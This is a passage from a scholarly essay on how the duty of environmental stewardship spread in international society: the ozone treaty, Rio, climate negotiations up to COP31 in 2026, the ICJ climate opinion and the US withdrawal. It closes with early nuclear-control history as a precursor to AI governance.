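That order of events fits poorly with the theory that countries protect the environment once they are rich enough, or polluted enough, for their citizens to demand it. Frank, Hironaka and Schofer (2000) tested this theory against a "top-down" alternative, in which the nation-state was redefined globally to include environmental protection among its basic responsibilities. They tracked five indicators across the twentieth century: national parks, local chapters of international environmental associations, memberships in intergovernmental environmental bodies, impact assessment laws and environment ministries. The top-down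 theory explained all five better. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries*, combine the two explanations. They argue that domestic conditions determine whether a country responds to foreign pressure, help with building capacity or the example of other countries.

If Frank and colleagues are right, this is good evidence for Falkner, since states were copying an idea of what a proper state has. It also explains why so many of the new laws and ministries were weak, since a government that creates a ministry because respectable governments have one does not necessarily want it to block projects such as dams. UNEP reports that many countries, often with donors' help, based their framework laws on foreign ones that did not suit local conditions, and left out concrete goals. Many also gave their new ministries little money or influence.

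### The ozone layer

States went furthest in turning the general duty into binding rules when they acted to protect the ozone layer. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants since the 1930s, and later in foam and spray cans. These gases are neither toxic nor flammable, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and more damage to crops and fisheries.

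Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs when the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, or when UNEP opened treaty talks in 1982. The talks stalled because each side proposed what it had already done. The Americans, Canadians and Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on spray cans, while the European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, wanted a limit on new capacity. In the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures", but did not agree on any specific ones.

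Eight weeks later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. The cause of this ozone hole was still in dispute on 16 September 1987, when two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The measurements that settled the question came out a few weeks later. Haas points out that the governments dealt with the uncertainty by having the cuts take effect unless scientists agreed they were unnecessary, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted delay.

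The chemical industry had partly changed its position by then. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if science showed they were harmful, but it fought regulation and, around 1980, cut back its research on substitutes. In 1986 the American industry's main lobby accepted international limits on growth, largely because it feared that Congress would otherwise regulate American firms alone. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify a phase-out. Eleven days later a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well, and on 24 March the company announced it would stop making CFCs. They brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. Chemists had known of possible substitutes for years, but these cost more, and hardly anyone would have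 bought them without a rule against CFCs.

Poorer countries used little of these gases but planned to use far more, as their citizens bought refrigerators. The negotiators gave them ten extra years to comply. They also banned trade in CFCs, and later in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out could not sell these goods to members. China and India still stayed out and asked who would pay. In London in June 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, a deadline they later brought forward to 1996 for rich countries. They also created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and gave rich and poor countries seven seats each on its executive committee. The American government at first opposed the fund, then accepted it with a clause stating that it set no precedent for other environmental problems. China joined the treaty in 1991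 and India in 1992.

Every UN member state has now ratified the protocol, and governments have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances they agreed to ban. In its 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Compliance has sometimes lapsed. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about two years. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those too.

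In *Global Environmental Responsibility in International Society* (2020), Falkner argues that the norm's success depended on powerful states that exported their domestic rules. Haas doubts that state leadership mattered much, because the United States pushed hard for ozone protection, opposed a strong biodiversity treaty and wavered on climate change. Falkner is clearly right about ozone, but the US record Haas cites suggests that no great power took responsibility for the norm as a whole. The United States led when its environmental lobby was stronger than the affected industry.

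### From Brundtland to Rio

An ozone treaty could succeed without settling the argument between North and South about growth. In 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted a purer version of the norm, the World Charter for Nature, sponsored by Zaire. It declared that every form of life deserved respect regardless of its worth to people. The vote was 111 to one, with the United States against and 18 countries, including Brazil, abstaining. Governments have largely ignored the charter since.

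A compromise fared better. In 1983 the Assembly called for an independent commission on environment and development. The Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland chaired it, and most of its members came from developing countries. Its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, made "sustainable development" famous, defining it as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The Founex experts had recommended growth for poor countries, and the commission wanted it in rich countries too, provided it used less energy and fewer materials.

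Much of the appeal of the phrase "sustainable development" was its vagueness. Bernstein reports that by 1992 writers had found as many as 40 definitions of it. Finance ministers could read it as permitting growth, and environment ministers could read it as limiting growth.

Brazil's change of course shows that the norm had acquired some force by the late 1980s. Satellite pictures of fires in the Amazon, and the murder of the rubber tappers' leader Chico Mendes in December 1988, brought the country worldwide criticism. Campaigners and foreign legislators pressed the World Bank to hold back loans. President José Sarney complained of foreign interference, but he also announced a programme to protect the forest, and his government offered to host the 1992 conference. Nobody had treated Brazil as a delinquent for clearing forest in 1972. On Floyd's distinction, it hardly matters whether Sarney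 was sincere, because he acted as though his country's reputation depended on its care for the environment.

At Rio, governments adopted a declaration of 27 principles and Agenda 21, an action plan in which Haas counts 2,509 recommendations. They also opened the climate and biodiversity conventions for signature. Malaysia and India were among the states that blocked a binding treaty on forests, and the United States refused to sign the biodiversity convention. Haas describes a tacit underlying bargain in which developing countries accepted that environment and development were compatible in the long run, so long as rich countries helped pay for pollution control that benefited everyone. The conference secretariat estimated the aid required at about $125 billion a year, roughly twice what rich countries were then giving for all purposes, and rich countries offered only a small part of it.

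### A shared duty in unequal shares

The bargain's legal form was the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which every state has a duty to protect the global environment but richer and more polluting states owe more. Okereke (2008), in *Equity Norms in Global Environmental Governance*, distinguishes two reasons for this difference, which are culpability, since industrialised countries caused most of the damage, and capability, since they have the money and technology to repair it. Developing countries prefer the first reason and developed countries the second. Governments included both in Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration. The American delegation then stated for the record that it rejected any interpretation of the principle that implied legal liability or reduced the responsibilities of developing countries.

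Okereke describes three ways of writing the principle into treaties. Negotiators can set different obligations, as when members of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste agreed to stop rich countries from shipping such waste to poor ones. They can set different deadlines, such as the ten extra years that poor countries received under the Montreal Protocol. Or they can have some members support others, as they did through the ozone fund.

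All three let a government accept the duty without immediately accepting the costs. Differentiation removed most of the fear of common standards that had made Brazil and others resist in 1972. It also gave poorer states a reason to defend the norm, which they could now cite when asking for money or accusing rich countries of neglecting their share. Without differentiation, China and India would probably have stayed out of the ozone treaty, and the climate convention would have had few members outside the industrialised world.

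Universality was rather easy to achieve on these terms, because many governments professed a duty that, for the time being, others had to carry out. The principle also gave no rule for deciding when a country had become rich or polluting enough to owe more. The two justifications lead to different answers, since a country that industrialises quickly gains capability long before it has caught up in accumulated pollution.

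### Did the norm survive its own success?

Bernstein accepts that environmental concern became part of the international order at Rio, "but not in the way originally envisaged". He calls the result liberal environmentalism, norms that maintain an open market economy and are meant to limit damage to ecosystems. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned that population and production could not go on expanding as they were. *Only One Earth*, the background book for the Stockholm conference, called for "loyalty to the Earth" and for large changes in how rich people lived. By 1987 the Brundtland commission wrote of "a new era of economic growth". In the Rio Declaration governments endorsed an open economic system that would lead to growth in all countries, and warned against using environmental rules as disguised barriers to trade. Bernstein asks why governments took environmentalism seriously only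 once it came with a programme that demanded growth.

His answer, as for Stockholm, is fit with the existing order. Haas disagrees, giving most of the credit to "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem and advise governments on it. The ozone treaty is Haas's best example. Atmospheric chemists identified the most harmful gases, and diplomats wrote the controls around those gases. But scientists had warned about many other problems with much less effect, and CFCs were unusual in having substitutes that the same companies could sell.

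Okereke's comparison of two principles, common heritage of mankind and common but differentiated responsibilities, supports Bernstein's theory. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that an international agency should manage the minerals of the deep seabed for the benefit of everyone, especially poor countries. The General Assembly declared the seabed "the common heritage of mankind" in 1970, and the negotiators of the Law of the Sea Convention devised a formula for sharing the proceeds. Many developed countries rejected that part of the treaty, and in 1994 the United States secured large market-friendly changes to it. Attempts to extend the idea to climate, biodiversity and Antarctica failed. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities had similar aims but left markets and ownership alone, and versions of it appear in nearly all global environmental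 treaties since 1992. Okereke concludes that fit with the market order mattered more than any other factor. Two cases cannot prove this, especially since nobody had mined the seabed commercially when he wrote.

Falkner agrees that environmental stewardship clashed with sovereignty, territoriality, the market and the pursuit of development, and that it underwent "considerable normative accommodation" to them. In his view, this accommodation allowed it to establish itself. New norms have to coexist with older ones that have stronger supporters, and they can adapt their outer principles without giving up their core. He also finds that stewardship fitted well with diplomacy and international law, both of which expanded, but made little or no difference to war, nationalism, the balance of power or great power management.

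Falkner's core is so thin, however, that almost any compromise would leave it intact, so this reply needs a case in which states put the duty before the market. The Montreal Protocol comes close. Under it, governments abolished a legal and profitable product and refused to trade in it with countries outside the treaty. They were less willing to let one country restrict trade on its own. In 1991 a panel under the world trade agreement ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna from boats whose nets killed dolphins, and the next year governments advised against such unilateral measures in the Rio Declaration. By 1992, stewardship could override free trade when states agreed on it together, but seldom otherwise. This changed what the market as an institution permitted, though much less than the environmentalists of 1972 had wanted.

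### Whaling, where no bargain followed

Whaling suggests what might have happened without accommodation. Whaling states set up the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 convention to manage their catches, but managed them badly. At Stockholm, governments called for a ten-year moratorium, which the commission refused. States with no whaling industry then joined the commission, some encouraged by campaigners, and in 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season.

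Greenpeace and its allies wanted a ban on whaling. Haas notes that whale biologists had suggested setting catches according to the state of each species. In the early 1990s the commission's scientists produced a method for calculating safe catches, but the members would not use it, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest. Whalers and their opponents had little to offer each other. Whalers had no substitute product to sell, and people who think it wrong to kill whales will not accept a quota in exchange for money.

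Norway had formally objected to the moratorium, so it was not bound by it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan hunted for years under an exemption for scientific research, lost a case over its Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice in 2014, and left the commission in 2019 to whale commercially in its own waters. Together the two countries now take several hundred whales a year, while the world's fleets once took tens of thousands. Both accept the duty to care for the environment but deny that it forbids whaling, which they defend as the sustainable use of a living resource.

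## How the duty has held up, 1992 to 2026

By the Earth Summit of 1992, almost every government professed a duty to protect the environment. Since then, governments have mostly argued about how much each of them owes, and their longest argument is over the climate. At the summit, they opened for signature the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which commits its members to preventing dangerous human interference with the climate system. Every state eventually joined.

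### Dividing the climate duty

The negotiators of the 1992 climate convention sorted its members into lists with different duties. All members had to count their greenhouse gas emissions and draw up programmes to limit them. Industrialised countries also had to take the lead by adopting policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels, and the richest of them had to help pay poorer countries' costs.

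At Kyoto in 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding limits that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 emissions for the years 2008 to 2012, while developing countries accepted none. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind. President Clinton signed the protocol anyway, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* traces the American opposition mainly to the exemption of large developing countries such as China and India. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, left the protocol in 2012.

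China's annual emissions passed those of the United States in about 2006. The lists of 1992 were becoming hard to defend on grounds of capability, though they still made sense on grounds of culpability because Americans had emitted far more in total.

More than a hundred leaders came to Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on a successor to Kyoto. In the last hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a short accord among themselves, under which each country would list whatever action it chose to take. Several smaller states objected to the procedure, so the conference "took note" of the text instead of adopting it.

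In 2015 governments formally adopted the Copenhagen approach in the Paris Agreement. Every member, rich or poor, must submit a pledge, report on its progress and submit a stronger pledge every five years. Together they aim to hold warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. But each government chooses its own target, and the agreement has no penalty for missing it.

Between Kyoto and Paris, the duty to act spread from about forty countries to nearly all of them, but it also became much less specific. This could mean that the norm deepened or that it was diluted. The core of the norm, as Falkner describes it, requires so little that it holds in either case, but a government that can set its own share of the effort has not accepted very much.

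### Special responsibilities without privileges

China emits almost a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and the United States about an eighth, so a promise by either counts for more than the promises of a hundred small states. In *Great powers and environmental responsibilities*, Buzan and Falkner ask whether such countries are "environmental great powers" with special responsibilities to match. They include both the power to harm the environment and the power to help it. A country can have the power to harm because it burns a great deal of coal or controls a large rainforest, and the power to help because it can finance, invent or manufacture the alternatives. China has a lot of both, since it burns more than half the world's coal and makes most of the world's solar panels. In the volume that contains the chapter, *Great powers, climate change, and global environmental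 responsibilities* (2022), Buzan and Falkner treat environmental power as neutral in itself and argue that the balance between its harmful and helpful uses affects how others see a country.

In the English School's sense, a great power must have size, accept the role, and be recognised in it by others. In an article published by his university, the LSE, Falkner says that the United States and China have come closest to this status in environmental matters, while the European Union aspires to it.

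The United States and China came closest to acting as great powers with a special responsibility for the climate in November 2014, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national climate targets together, a year before the Paris Agreement. That cooperation didn't last. Falkner and Buzan (2022), in *Great powers, climate change and global responsibilities*, conclude that great powers have played a prominent part in writing environmental rules but have often failed to provide the leadership to make them work. They argue that no system of great power management has emerged for the climate because the powers disagree profoundly about what each of them owes, and because it is difficult to match special responsibilities with privileges.

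The second reason is that nobody has thought of a reward for cutting emissions comparable to the veto, which the five permanent members of the Security Council received in 1945 in return for accepting a special responsibility for peace. A large emitter that accepts a special responsibility pays for the cuts, while its rivals share the benefit. Falkner and Buzan think this could change if governments come to treat climate change as a threat to security, especially if warming passes 2°C. Some governments tried this in December 2021, when Ireland and Niger proposed that the Security Council take climate change into account in its work on conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members voted in favour, but India voted against, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution.

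### The judges' answer

The large emitters were unwilling to define their own responsibilities, so Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, sought an opinion from the International Court of Justice. It took up a proposal by law students from several island states, and in March 2023 it persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the court what international law requires of states on climate change. The Assembly adopted the request without a vote, and the court gave its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025.

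Some high-emitting countries had argued that the climate treaties take precedence in deciding what states owe. The judges rejected this, as IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) points out. They found that customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, also requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate to protect it. The first duty is recognisably Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, applied to greenhouse gases, which cross every border.

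These duties also bind states outside the treaties. In the text published by the United Nations, the judges reasoned that treaties and custom are separate sources of law, and that customary duties are the same for every state. A state that complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties has probably met most of its customary duties, though not necessarily all of them. A state outside the treaties might meet its customary duties by cooperating with the members as if it were one. If it doesn't cooperate in this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to those duties. A government that leaves a treaty is therefore still bound by customary law, but it loses its clearest way of showing that it complies.

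The standard is mostly one of effort. States must use all the means at their disposal, but a government that does so hasn't broken the law if emissions rise anyway. The judges also closed some loopholes that the Paris Agreement had seemed to leave open. A government cannot meet its duty to adopt climate policies by adopting just any policy as a formality, and it cannot present its actions as "an entirely voluntary contribution" beyond scrutiny. The judges also considered it important for states to assess the climate effects of particularly large projects beforehand.

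The court was unanimous. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the court described the duties as owed to the international community as a whole, which in principle lets any state complain of a breach, even if it cannot prove damage to itself. In many cases a state could do little more than complain, because advisory opinions are not binding and neither China nor the United States accepts the court's general jurisdiction over disputes. National courts are a more promising route. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) mentions a ruling in which judges cited the opinion and found that the Dutch government had done too little to protect the inhabitants of Bonaire, a Caribbean island under its rule.

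Fifteen judges cannot create a primary institution, so how states responded to the opinion is better evidence. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to eight, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution supporting it (allAfrica, 2026). Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. According to Internazionale, the American government had campaigned for Vanuatu to withdraw the text and won over only a handful of oil-producing and authoritarian states, though that description fits Liberia less well than Saudi Arabia.

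The result was a heavy defeat for the United States, but also a small retreat from 2023, when no government had wanted to be seen opposing the request. Some governments that had accepted the request were unwilling to endorse the answer.

### Effects on the older institutions

The fourth test is how stewardship fits with the older institutions of international society. In *Environmental Stewardship between Consolidation and Contestation*, Falkner (2021) divides them into those that grew alongside stewardship, those it challenged and those it barely touched. This division mostly matches what has happened since 1992.

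Diplomacy and international law have clearly grown. The UNFCCC's members hold an annual conference of the parties (COP), which drew a few thousand people in 1995 and now draws tens of thousands. Researchers had counted nearly 3,000 climate lawsuits worldwide by the end of 2024. However, growth alone is weak evidence that the norm is deep, since diplomats can hold more meetings whether or not it is.

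The challenges to sovereignty and territoriality are more informative. A government that has joined the Paris Agreement still decides its own energy policy, but it has to explain that policy to others at fixed intervals, and foreign experts review the explanation. Sovereignty used to include freedom from this kind of obligation. Territoriality is changing in limited ways because some land is being submerged. In the 2025 opinion, the judges addressed two questions that lawyers had little reason to ask until recently. They wrote that a state which loses part of what made it a state, such as its land, does not necessarily cease to be one. They also found that states need not redraw their maritime boundaries as coastlines retreat.

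The clearest case involving the market is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on the emissions from making steel, cement and certain other goods imported from January 2026 onward. In 1992 governments advised against environmental trade measures taken by one country alone. The EU now has one covering billions of euros of trade, although developing countries object to it at every COP. They see it as making them pay for a problem that Europe did more to cause, so it also revives the old dispute about development.

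The institutions that stewardship barely changed, such as war and nationalism, are the ones through which states compete. Armies are large emitters, yet at Kyoto governments agreed to leave multilateral military operations out of national emissions totals. When fires in the Amazon drew foreign criticism in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro told the General Assembly it was a fallacy to call the forest a heritage of humankind, and many Brazilians agreed with him. Falkner's list suggests that stewardship changed the rules of cooperation but not those of rivalry. Stewardship therefore passes the fourth test only in part, and it is vulnerable whenever rivalry dominates, as it has in the 2020s.

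### The high seas and plastic

Climate is an unusually hard problem, so this section also considers two newer negotiations. In June 2023 governments adopted a treaty on wildlife in the high seas, the nearly two-thirds of the ocean outside any country's waters. Members can create protected areas there by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus, must assess the environmental effects of new activities, and will share the profits from products made with the genes of marine organisms. The treaty includes the principle of the common heritage of humankind, which had seemed abandoned everywhere except the seabed. By the time it came into force on 17 January 2026, more than 80 states had ratified it, including China, Japan and Brazil. The United States had signed but not ratified it, and Russia had dissociated itself from the text.

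Existing regional bodies still manage most fishing, often badly, and a member that objects to a protected area can opt out under certain conditions. Even so, this treaty protects places that belong to nobody, and protecting such places is the part of Principle 21 that is hardest to explain by self-interest.

The plastics talks have been less successful. In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. They failed to reach agreement by that deadline in Busan, South Korea, and failed again in Geneva in August 2025. Around a hundred countries want limits on how much plastic the world produces. Oil and petrochemical producers, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, will discuss only waste, and the United States has also opposed production limits. The negotiators decide by consensus, so a few producers can block an agreement.

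No country in either negotiation denied that it should care for the environment. The outcomes seem to have differed because of who would lose money. Few companies outside fishing and shipping earn much from the high seas, while plastic is one of the oil industry's main hopes for growth. Stewardship was enough to produce a treaty where opposition was weak, much as in 1992.

### The American exit

The United States has gone further than blocking a text by withdrawing from the Paris Agreement for a second time. Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The United States gave formal notice on 27 January 2025 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025), and the exit took effect a year later.

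By then he had announced a larger withdrawal, in a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 that directed the US government to leave 66 international bodies. The Sabin Center's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* quotes the administration's description of them as "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful". IISD counts 31 UN bodies and 35 others. They include the UNFCCC, the IUCN, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity. The list does not include the ozone treaties or the UN Environment Programme.

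According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the United States notified the UN Secretary-General on 27 February 2026 that it was leaving the climate convention, although people often say it left in January. Withdrawal takes effect a year after the Secretary-General receives the notice, so the country remains a member until 27 February 2027. It is the first state to leave. Its membership had been nominal for some time. Carbon Brief reports that it had stopped paying its share of the core budget, about 22 per cent, had failed to report its emissions in 2025, and had sent no delegation to that year's COP.

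Carbon Brief asked several specialists what the exit would change, and most thought it would change very little. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, said that losing one of its 196 members would not make the regime collapse, although it might have ten years earlier. But Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator and one of the main legal designers of the Paris Agreement, said that the United States had often acted as a broker and that the other countries might find it harder to agree without it.

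They disagreed about whether the decision can be reversed. Some American lawyers think a future president could rejoin the convention under the Senate's 1992 approval, with membership resuming 90 days after the paperwork. Nobody has tested this in court, and Depledge believes the United States cannot return. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives went to the COP in November 2026 to argue for a return. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that one of them, Yassamin Ansari, expected America to resume a broader leading role only under a Democratic administration taking office in 2029.

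### The failure at Antalya

That conference, COP31, took place in Antalya under a joint Turkish and Australian presidency. It became the longest COP in history and ended on 22 November without adopting its main political text, the "Antalya Pact". The final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, called for deep and rapid cuts in emissions, and set an aim of raising electricity to 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, notes that the draft did not explicitly recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels, which governments had agreed on in Dubai in 2023.

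According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, describe this as European bullying. They write for the Third World Network, which is close to developing-country negotiators, and rely partly on unnamed sources. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition from fossil fuels, and falsely claimed the support of 130 countries. Many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on money. One negotiator complained that European governments preached against fossil fuels while buying gas from Africa.

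In both accounts, the governments all claimed to be upholding the duty but disagreed bitterly about its terms. Those that brought down the pact thought it required too little. Those willing to adopt it objected to the rich countries' failure to pay, and some also objected to any limit on selling oil and gas.

The conference still adopted many measures, most of them limited or procedural. Governments agreed on a mechanism to help workers and regions through the shift to clean energy, support for countries struck by climate disasters, and decisions on national adaptation plans and technology. They failed to agree on the programme for cutting emissions faster, guidance for future pledges, and reforms to how they take decisions. Under the draft rules of procedure, these three items automatically go onto the next session's agenda. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to the 35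 per cent electricity target, and growing coalitions backed "roadmaps" for leaving fossil fuels behind.

Biniaz's warning about the absence of an American broker seems more convincing after the Antalya climate summit. It is hard to be sure, though, because the 2009 Copenhagen summit nearly collapsed even with an American president there.

### One withdrawal or many

One great power, the United States, has now withdrawn its consent to the climate duty in words and deeds, which is how decline begins on Friedner Parrat's model. Trump rejected more than a treaty when he told the General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". He still supports some environmental care at home. He regularly promises Americans clean air and water, and in July 2025 he set up a commission on conserving the country's land and wildlife. But he denies that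 the United States owes any such care to the rest of the world, which is the part of the norm that concerns international society.

Hardly any other government has copied the US withdrawal. When the exit from Paris took effect in January 2026, the United States was still "the only country to have left", according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. Russia and Saudi Arabia voted with the United States in May, but they have stayed in the climate treaties, where they can slow progress. Even North Korea is a member. Governments that care very little about foreign opinion still think it worth belonging, which is some evidence of the norm's strength, although membership requires almost nothing of them.

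No one has done much to condemn him either. UN officials expressed regret, but no government imposed a penalty. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, argued in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that the decision would harm American jobs and living standards, which is an appeal to self-interest rather than duty.

The usual response has been to carry on, but with less energy. Philanthropists led by Michael Bloomberg promised to cover the American share of the UNFCCC's budget. But only about a third of the Paris Agreement's members had submitted their new pledges by the end of September 2025, more than seven months after the deadline.

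The United States has done more damage by pressuring other governments than by the example it has set. In October 2025 governments were about to adopt a charge on emissions from shipping, which they had approved in draft that April. The Trump administration threatened supporters with tariffs and their negotiators with visa restrictions, and a majority voted to postpone the decision for a year. Those governments still believed in the duty, but they had learned that the United States might punish them for acting on it.

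The duty seems to have stalled rather than declined. States have written it into more law than ever, and only one has openly renounced its international side. Yet they struggle to agree on anything that costs money, and they now vote on questions they used to settle by consensus. The court opinion and the 2026 resolution fit uncomfortably well with Friedner Parrat's suspicion that formalisation may mark an institution's peak. If two or three more large emitters gave notice of withdrawal and other states barely reacted, that would be a decline.

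### Worse results under a stronger norm

By most measures, the norm didn't work even while it was rising, which makes a stall matter more. According to the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists who track emissions, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to 38 billion in 2025. The concentration of the gas in the air rose from about 327 parts per million in 1972, the year of the Stockholm conference, to about 356 in 1992, the year of the Earth Summit, and more than 425 in 2025.

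In October 2026 UNEP estimated that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century even if governments kept their current pledges. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports that this is 0.3°C higher than the previous year's estimate. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) puts the increase at 0.1°C, presumably because UNEP's previous estimate was a range from 2.3 to 2.5°C. Both articles attribute part of the rise to the United States. Emissions growth in the G20 as a whole slowed in 2025, with the United States as the major exception.

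Wildlife has fared no better. The conservation group WWF reported in 2024 that the populations of wild vertebrates it monitors had shrunk by an average of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020. That figure averages changes across populations, so it doesn't mean that 73 per cent of animals have gone, and a few steep declines can make it much larger. The IUCN's Red List, a steadier measure, classes more than 48,000 of some 172,000 assessed species as threatened. In 2010 governments set themselves twenty biodiversity targets for 2020, and a UN review found that they had fully met none.

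Defenders of the norm can argue, with some justification, that things would have been worse without it. Before the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected more than 3°C of warming this century, and emissions have grown more slowly since the mid-2010s than in the decade before. But much of the improvement comes from cheap solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy did a lot to make these cheap, and both governments had motives besides protecting the environment. In *Climate Capitalism* (2010), Peter Newell and Matthew Paterson, who later reviewed Falkner's book in *Perspectives on Politics* (2022), argued that climate policy needs the backing of powerful businesses that stand to profit from it. On that view, the norm may have started the subsidies, but profit explains how far the technology spread.

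The more radical reply is that a norm can be deep and still ineffective. Sovereignty is the deepest norm there is, and states violate it constantly. A primary institution defines what states are supposed to be, so it is strong if violators have to make excuses, whatever the state of the atmosphere. Falkner himself comes close to this position in E-International Relations' *Interview* (2021), where he called the change "shallow" and said that environmental cooperation was "still more a procedural than substantive norm". States feel more obliged to take part in negotiations than to do what they have agreed.

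The reply is fair, but it weakens the theory more than Falkner allows. In the same interview he conceded that failing at stewardship "does not yet call into question a state's rightful membership", which a primary institution should help to define. States often violate sovereignty too, but they can face serious consequences for it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the General Assembly deplored the invasion in March 2022 with 141 votes, the same number that supported the climate opinion four years later. Dozens of governments imposed sanctions, and the Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council.

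The events of 2026 also damaged the procedural version of the norm. If the duty is mainly to attend, report and explain oneself, then the United States has broken it. It stopped attending, stopped reporting and gave notice of withdrawal, yet its standing as a state has not changed. This isn't decisive, because great powers get away with things that others don't. A small country that did the same might lose aid or trade. Several of the EU's recent trade deals make respect for the Paris Agreement an essential term, which would let the EU suspend them if a partner left, though it has not yet had occasion to do so.

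## Attempts to make dangerous technology a shared responsibility, 1945 to 2022

Governments tried to manage the dangers of atomic energy together before they tried to do the same for the environment. In January 1946, in its first resolution, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose how to rid national arsenals of atomic weapons and keep atomic energy peaceful. In later decades governments negotiated over germs, nerve gas and human cloning. These efforts could have produced a general norm that states are responsible to everyone for preventing grave harm from the technologies they develop or host. Such a norm might be called technology stewardship. If it already existed when diplomats took up AI, they would only have to extend it, but they would have much more to do if the earlier efforts had produced only separate bans on particular weapons.

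### The plan for international ownership

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, asked a panel of advisers how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the dams and power stations of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The panel concluded that inspection alone would fail. A country that enriches uranium for power stations has done much of the work needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess whether the people running legal plants intended to make one.

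The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries would keep the safer activities, such as research with small reactors. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant the authority didn't run would be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

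President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch had added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy atomic weapons before the controls were in place. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

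*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 studies that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, some of which try to explain why the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. These explanations are compatible, but the worry about sovereignty seems especially relevant here. Governments would have lost control of a mineral in their own soil under the Baruch Plan, whereas Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration let them keep their resources if they accepted one condition on how they used them.

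### Two classes of state

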